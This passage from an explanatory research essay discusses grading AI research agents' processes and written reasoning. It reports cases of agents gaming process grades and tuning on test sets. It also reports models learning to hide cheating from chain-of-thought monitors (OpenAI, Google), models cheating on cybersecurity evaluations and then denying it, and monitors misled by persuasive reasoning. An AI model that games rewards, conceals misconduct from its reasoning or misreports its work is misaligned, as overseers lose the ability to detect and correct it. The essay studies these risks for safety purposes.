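Agents can still game the process grade when the outcome carries more weight. In Wang, Friedland and colleagues' training, before any penalty, a run that passed its tests earned at least 0.5 and one that failed earned at most −0.8. Good process could not make a failing run outrank a passing one, yet the agent still learned to repeat useless commands. This is probably because the process grade applied only when none of the runs in a group passed or at least 75% did. When every run failed, only the process grade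 separated them.

An outcome metric does not protect against a shortcut that raises both the outcome and process scores. Suppose an agent trains the same classifier with 30 random seeds, then runs one script that tests all 30 versions on the test set and keeps the best. Accuracy rises by luck, as it did when Wen and colleagues' agents picked lucky seeds. The agent can also meet another criterion by reporting the average and spread over many seeds, and a judge that counts commands will count only one use of the test set. This run could earn a higher reward than an honest run on both outcome and process.

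The team could close this loophole by counting how many classifiers the agent measures on the test set rather than how many commands it runs. It could also measure final accuracy on pictures the agent has never had access to, where the version that scored well by luck would lose its advantage.

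## Effects of grading an agent's written reasoning

A judge would easily catch an agent that picked a lucky seed if the agent wrote in its reasoning that it planned to keep whichever classifier did best on the test set. Written reasoning can also show why an agent chose an experiment or dropped an idea, so a judge needs it to grade the quality of the agent's reasoning. But an agent trained on those grades learns to write what gets good grades, and its written reasoning may then stop showing how it decides.

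Suppose each of four runs at the classifier task receives its outcome score as its reward, or zero if the grader catches it tuning on the test set. The table shows each run's reward minus the group's average under two graders, one that checks only the written reasoning for tuning and one that checks only the commands.

| Run | Outcome | Grader reads the reasoning | Grader reads the commands |
|---|---|---|---|
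| Tuned on the test set and wrote about it | 0.9 | −0.500 | −0.275 |
| Tuned on the test set without writing about it | 0.9 | +0.400 | −0.275 |
| Honest, good result | 0.7 | +0.200 | +0.425 |
| Honest, weak result | 0.4 | −0.100 | +0.125 |

When the grader reads only the agent's reasoning and penalizes the cheating it finds there, training reinforces cheating that the agent doesn't mention more than honest work. The penalty may still reduce cheating at first, because an agent that nearly always mentions its cheating will nearly always be penalized. The problem grows as unmentioned cheating becomes more common.

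### What happened when penalties reached the reasoning

In March 2025, Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI reported an early experiment in grading an agent's written reasoning. They trained a reasoning model on coding tasks where it could cheat, for example by making a program exit before the tests ran. A second model read the reasoning and flagged plans to cheat, which was often easy because the first model wrote things like "Let's hack". The team then reduced the first model's reward when its reasoning was flagged. A little of this training made the model more capable and reduced its cheating, but with more training it learned to hide its intentions and continued to cheat.

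Google later did something similar by accident in a training run where a penalty for taking shortcuts also applied to the model's written reasoning (Dragan and Popa, 2026, *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely*). According to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform* (Cheng, 2026), the terms the model used when it openly discussed shortcuts became 61% less frequent over the run, but signs of shortcuts in its solutions rose by 26%. The share of shortcuts it took without mentioning them also rose, from 11.2% to 36.4%.

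If the 26% rise reflects the number of shortcuts, the model took 126 by the end for every 100 at the start. The number it didn't mention rose from about 11 to 46, while the number it mentioned fell only from about 89 to 80. It would then still have mentioned most of its shortcuts, but in fewer or milder words. Someone who tracked only the telltale words would have thought the penalty was working.

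Mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run in which Google hid the reasoning from the grader, so the penalty probably caused the decline. The run was small and not part of any production model, so the size of the effect may differ elsewhere.

### Reasoning exposed to graders by mistake

Other developers have found that graders could read the reasoning of models they later released. Anthropic disclosed in its *Alignment Risk Update* (2026) that this happened in about 8% of training episodes for Claude Mythos Preview. The same error affected Claude Opus 4.6 and Sonnet 4.6. An earlier, separate error had exposed the reasoning in fewer than 0.01% of Opus 4.6's samples to graders. Graders had also seen the reasoning of Claude Opus 4, apparently because Anthropic had not decided whether to avoid this. The nonprofit Redwood Research discusses the Mythos Preview case in *Anthropic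 repeatedly accidentally trained against the CoT, demonstrating inadequate processes*.

OpenAI found a similar mistake in the training of several models, including GPT-5.4 Thinking, for which the affected grader scored 1.5% of trajectories. It looked for damage and found no clear signs of it. Graders that could see the reasoning agreed with graders that could not about as often as two slightly reworded versions of the grader without access agreed with each other. OpenAI's measure of how easily a monitor could catch misbehaviour also stayed fairly constant during the affected training. The company then ran several further experiments, and in all but one, graders saw the reasoning in more samples than they had in the training of any released model. The properties of the reasoning that OpenAI measured did not change substantially.

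Redwood Research mostly accepts this analysis in *A review of "Investigating the consequences of accidentally grading CoT during RL"*, but points out that the tests could miss a narrow effect. A model that mentioned harmful goals in 0.1% of the affected trajectories, and lost reward only in those trajectories, could learn to stop mentioning them without changing any of the scores that OpenAI tracked. The reviewer put the chance that the training had suppressed such mentions at perhaps 3%.

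A team can test whether a grader uses the agent's written reasoning by changing only that text and checking whether the reward changes. Redwood Research also suggests reading 100 random examples of exactly what the grader receives. A careful reader would almost certainly find an episode that exposes the reasoning if 8% of episodes do, but would find none at least 99% of the time if fewer than 0.01% do.

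Training an agent's final output to look good can change its written reasoning even when the grader never sees that reasoning, because the same model writes both, largely with the same weights. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* (2025) describes this effect and another that involves no grading at all. A team that reads the reasoning to find and fix loopholes in its training tasks may end up keeping the models whose shortcuts it didn't notice.

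Grading a research agent's plans and log entries might therefore also affect its private reasoning. If a judge reads that reasoning when choosing training examples, training on those examples would also push the reasoning toward what the judge favors, even if nobody uses the grade as an RL reward.

### Monitoring is getting harder anyway

Developers want to keep agents' written reasoning informative because they use it to monitor them. A monitor is a model that reads a run to flag misconduct, and an agent is "monitorable" to the extent that monitors can catch its misconduct. Researchers at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) track the properties that make agents monitorable. In *Evidence & Trends in AI Monitorability*, Taylor, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues (2026) found that many of these properties are weakening, some faster than expected. AISI gives a shorter account in *How AI systems are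 becoming harder to monitor* (2026).

Written reasoning may become less useful for monitoring in later models even if a team never grades it. In *What affects chain-of-thought monitorability across the model lifecycle?*, Wang, Low and colleagues at OpenAI (2026) found that better pretraining and some changes in architecture help models solve problems without written reasoning. RL and training on text from other models can also give a model more control over what its reasoning contains.

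Models also leave things out of their reasoning in ordinary use. AISI ran five leading models through 475 cybersecurity test runs each, and all five cheated, according to Help Net Security's *AI models cheat on cybersecurity evaluations, then fail to admit it* (2026). They often did not mention the cheating in their reasoning, and sometimes wrote hardly anything at the step where they cheated. When asked afterwards, they admitted to wrongdoing less than half the time. If a model doesn't mention a shortcut, that therefore doesn't prove that training on reasoning caused the omission, which is why Google's comparison run is useful.

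### What a process judge may read

A team can show its judge the agent's private reasoning, or the plans and notes the agent writes for others, or only its actions, code and logs. Orchard and RubricEM both show the agent's reasoning to the judge that supplies the reward. Their benchmark gains don't show whether the reasoning became a less reliable guide to the agent's decisions.

| Material | What the judge can learn from it | Main risk if the grade trains the agent |
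|---|---|---|
| Actions, code and logs | What the agent did and what came back | Useless checks that look careful |
| Plans and notes | The agent's stated reasons, and whether it acted on them | Plausible reasons written for the judge |
| Private reasoning | Doubts, rejected options and intentions that the agent never logged | Omission of whatever costs reward |

Without any text from the agent, a judge often can't tell a planned test from trial and error. Suppose the agent trains a classifier at five learning rates. The learning rate controls how much each training step changes the model. The agent would run the same commands whether it was testing a prediction that high rates make training unstable or trying numbers until one worked.

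The rule about logging hypotheses recovers much of this information. An agent that writes "accuracy should collapse above 0.1" before it starts may have invented the reason for the judge's benefit, but it has committed to a prediction that could be wrong. Private reasoning doesn't commit the agent in this way, because nobody expects it to stand by a passing thought.

Some faults appear only in private reasoning. If the agent in Zhang and Li's study had kept its remark about the missing gene out of its notes, a judge who couldn't read its private reasoning would have seen a correct answer after a reasonable search. Shi and colleagues' grader also had trouble recognising experiments as tests when the log contained little reasoning.

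Agents' explanations of their own work can mislead reviewers. Help Net Security's *What happens to oversight when AI agents write a lab's own code* (2026) describes a study by researchers at Oxford and SaferAI of how AI companies review code written by agents. The researchers warn that reviewers who receive the agent's explanation along with its code tend to accept the stated intent. They analysed possible failures in a typical company and did not measure how often reviewers are misled.

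AISI measured how seeing an agent's reasoning affects an AI monitor. In a simulated security task, GPT-6.2 Astra looked for violations by GPT-6 Astra. It missed 19% of the violating runs when it saw only the actions and 51% when it also saw the full reasoning, according to Exame's *IA escreve justificativas falsas para as próprias respostas* (2026). Related models may share blind spots, but that alone doesn't explain the difference, because both conditions used the same pair. The number of runs is unknown, and the result may be specific to this task. OpenAI's *Evaluating chain-of-thought monitorability* (2025) notes that in other tests, monitors that read reasoning have done far better than monitors limited to actions and outputs.

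A judge could grade the agent's actions before reading its explanation. If the explanation then raises the grade, the judge should have to cite a result or command that supports the change. This would make it harder for a persuasive explanation to hide a violation, although nobody seems to have tested it on research agents.

### Whether to reward reasoning text

Google avoids training directly against its monitors or using their output as a training signal. *Gemini 4 Argon*, by Zvi Mowshowitz, quotes this policy and Google's appeal to other companies to keep reasoning transparent. OpenAI has built a system that scans its training runs for graders with access to reasoning. The argument for such policies is that a process grade may improve an agent somewhat, but if it makes the reasoning unreliable, a monitor may miss serious misconduct. The company may not notice this problem, because a model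 that has learned to hide misconduct can produce reasoning that shows no sign of it.

Researchers who want to grade reasoning reply that it accounts for much of the quality of research. An expert wants to know whether the agent considered another explanation and why it rejected it, and the agent's actions don't always show this. *Chain of Thought Monitorability* warns that training on reasoning may make it less faithful, but also says such training could teach models to reason more safely and help people supervise work that is hard to evaluate. It calls for more research on the trade-off.

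The penalties in Baker's and Google's runs also differ from most research rubrics. They gave the model a reason not to mention shortcuts, whereas a rubric that credits considering a second explanation gives it a reason to write one down. The agent may then write paragraphs of doubt that don't affect its decisions, but this doesn't obviously teach it to hide cheating. The difference disappears once the rubric includes a gate or a negative criterion. If the judge cancels the reward because the private reasoning shows that the agent looked at the test labels, the agent has the same incentive as in Google's run to leave that out of its reasoning.

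A compromise is to reward the agent for its actions and for plans it logged in advance, and to let a separate monitor read the private reasoning without affecting the reward. The team would give up some detail in its process grades. It would also have to avoid discarding every run the monitor flags, since training on the remaining runs would favour agents that cheat without mentioning it in their reasoning.

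### An experiment that would separate the two positions

None of these studies tests whether reading private reasoning makes a process grade enough better to justify the risk. To find out, a team could train copies of the same research agent on the same tasks, with the same computing budget and outcome metric, and vary only the process grade:

1. No process grade.
2. A grade from actions, code and logs.
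3. A grade that also uses plans and notes.
4. A grade that also uses private reasoning.

The fourth group should have two versions, one with a rubric that only gives credit for good reasoning and one that also penalises signs of misconduct. Each version needs several training runs, with measurements at several points in each run, because Baker's agents improved before they began to hide their intentions.

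After training, experts would judge each agent's research without knowing which agent produced it, and the team would check the results on new data. The team would also give the agents new tasks that deliberately include a way to cheat, such as a readable copy of the test labels. Software outside the agents' control would record every use of it. A monitor not used in training would then try to identify the cheating runs, once with access to the agents' written reasoning and once without.

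Guan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *Open Sourcing Monitorability Evaluations*, have released datasets and code that could help with this. Their metric, called g-mean², works as follows:

score = share of misbehaving runs that the monitor catches × share of clean runs that it clears

A monitor that catches 80% of the cheating and clears 90% of the honest runs scores 0.72, and one that flags everything scores zero.

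The team should also test whether the reasoning reflects the agent's decisions. *Transparency Disclosures for Chain-of-Thought Monitorability* (Davies and Bearman, 2026), an audit of AI companies' disclosures, recommends several tests because reasoning can mislead in different ways. An agent may justify a choice it has already made, so a tester can plant a hint that changes its answer and see whether its reasoning mentions the hint. The reasoning may help the agent compute an answer without describing how, so a tester can alter the reasoning and see whether the answer changes. The reasoning may also carry information in its exact wording, in which case paraphrasing it should worsen the agent's performance.

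The experiment would need to be large to detect small effects. About 100 cheating runs per group would be enough to detect a rise in silent cheating as big as the one at Google. Detecting a rise from 11% to 14% would take about 1,900 per group, and detecting the rare omissions that worry Redwood Research would take far more.

If the agents graded on plans and notes did research as good as the agents graded on private reasoning, there would be little reason to let the judge read private reasoning. If grading private reasoning improved the research and the monitor still caught as much cheating, developers who refuse to grade it would have a weaker case. If it improved the research but made the monitor worse, the choice would depend on how much harm an undetected violation could do. A team might accept a slightly worse monitor for an agent confined to the classifier task, but it would have less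 reason to do so for an agent that can change the company's own training code.
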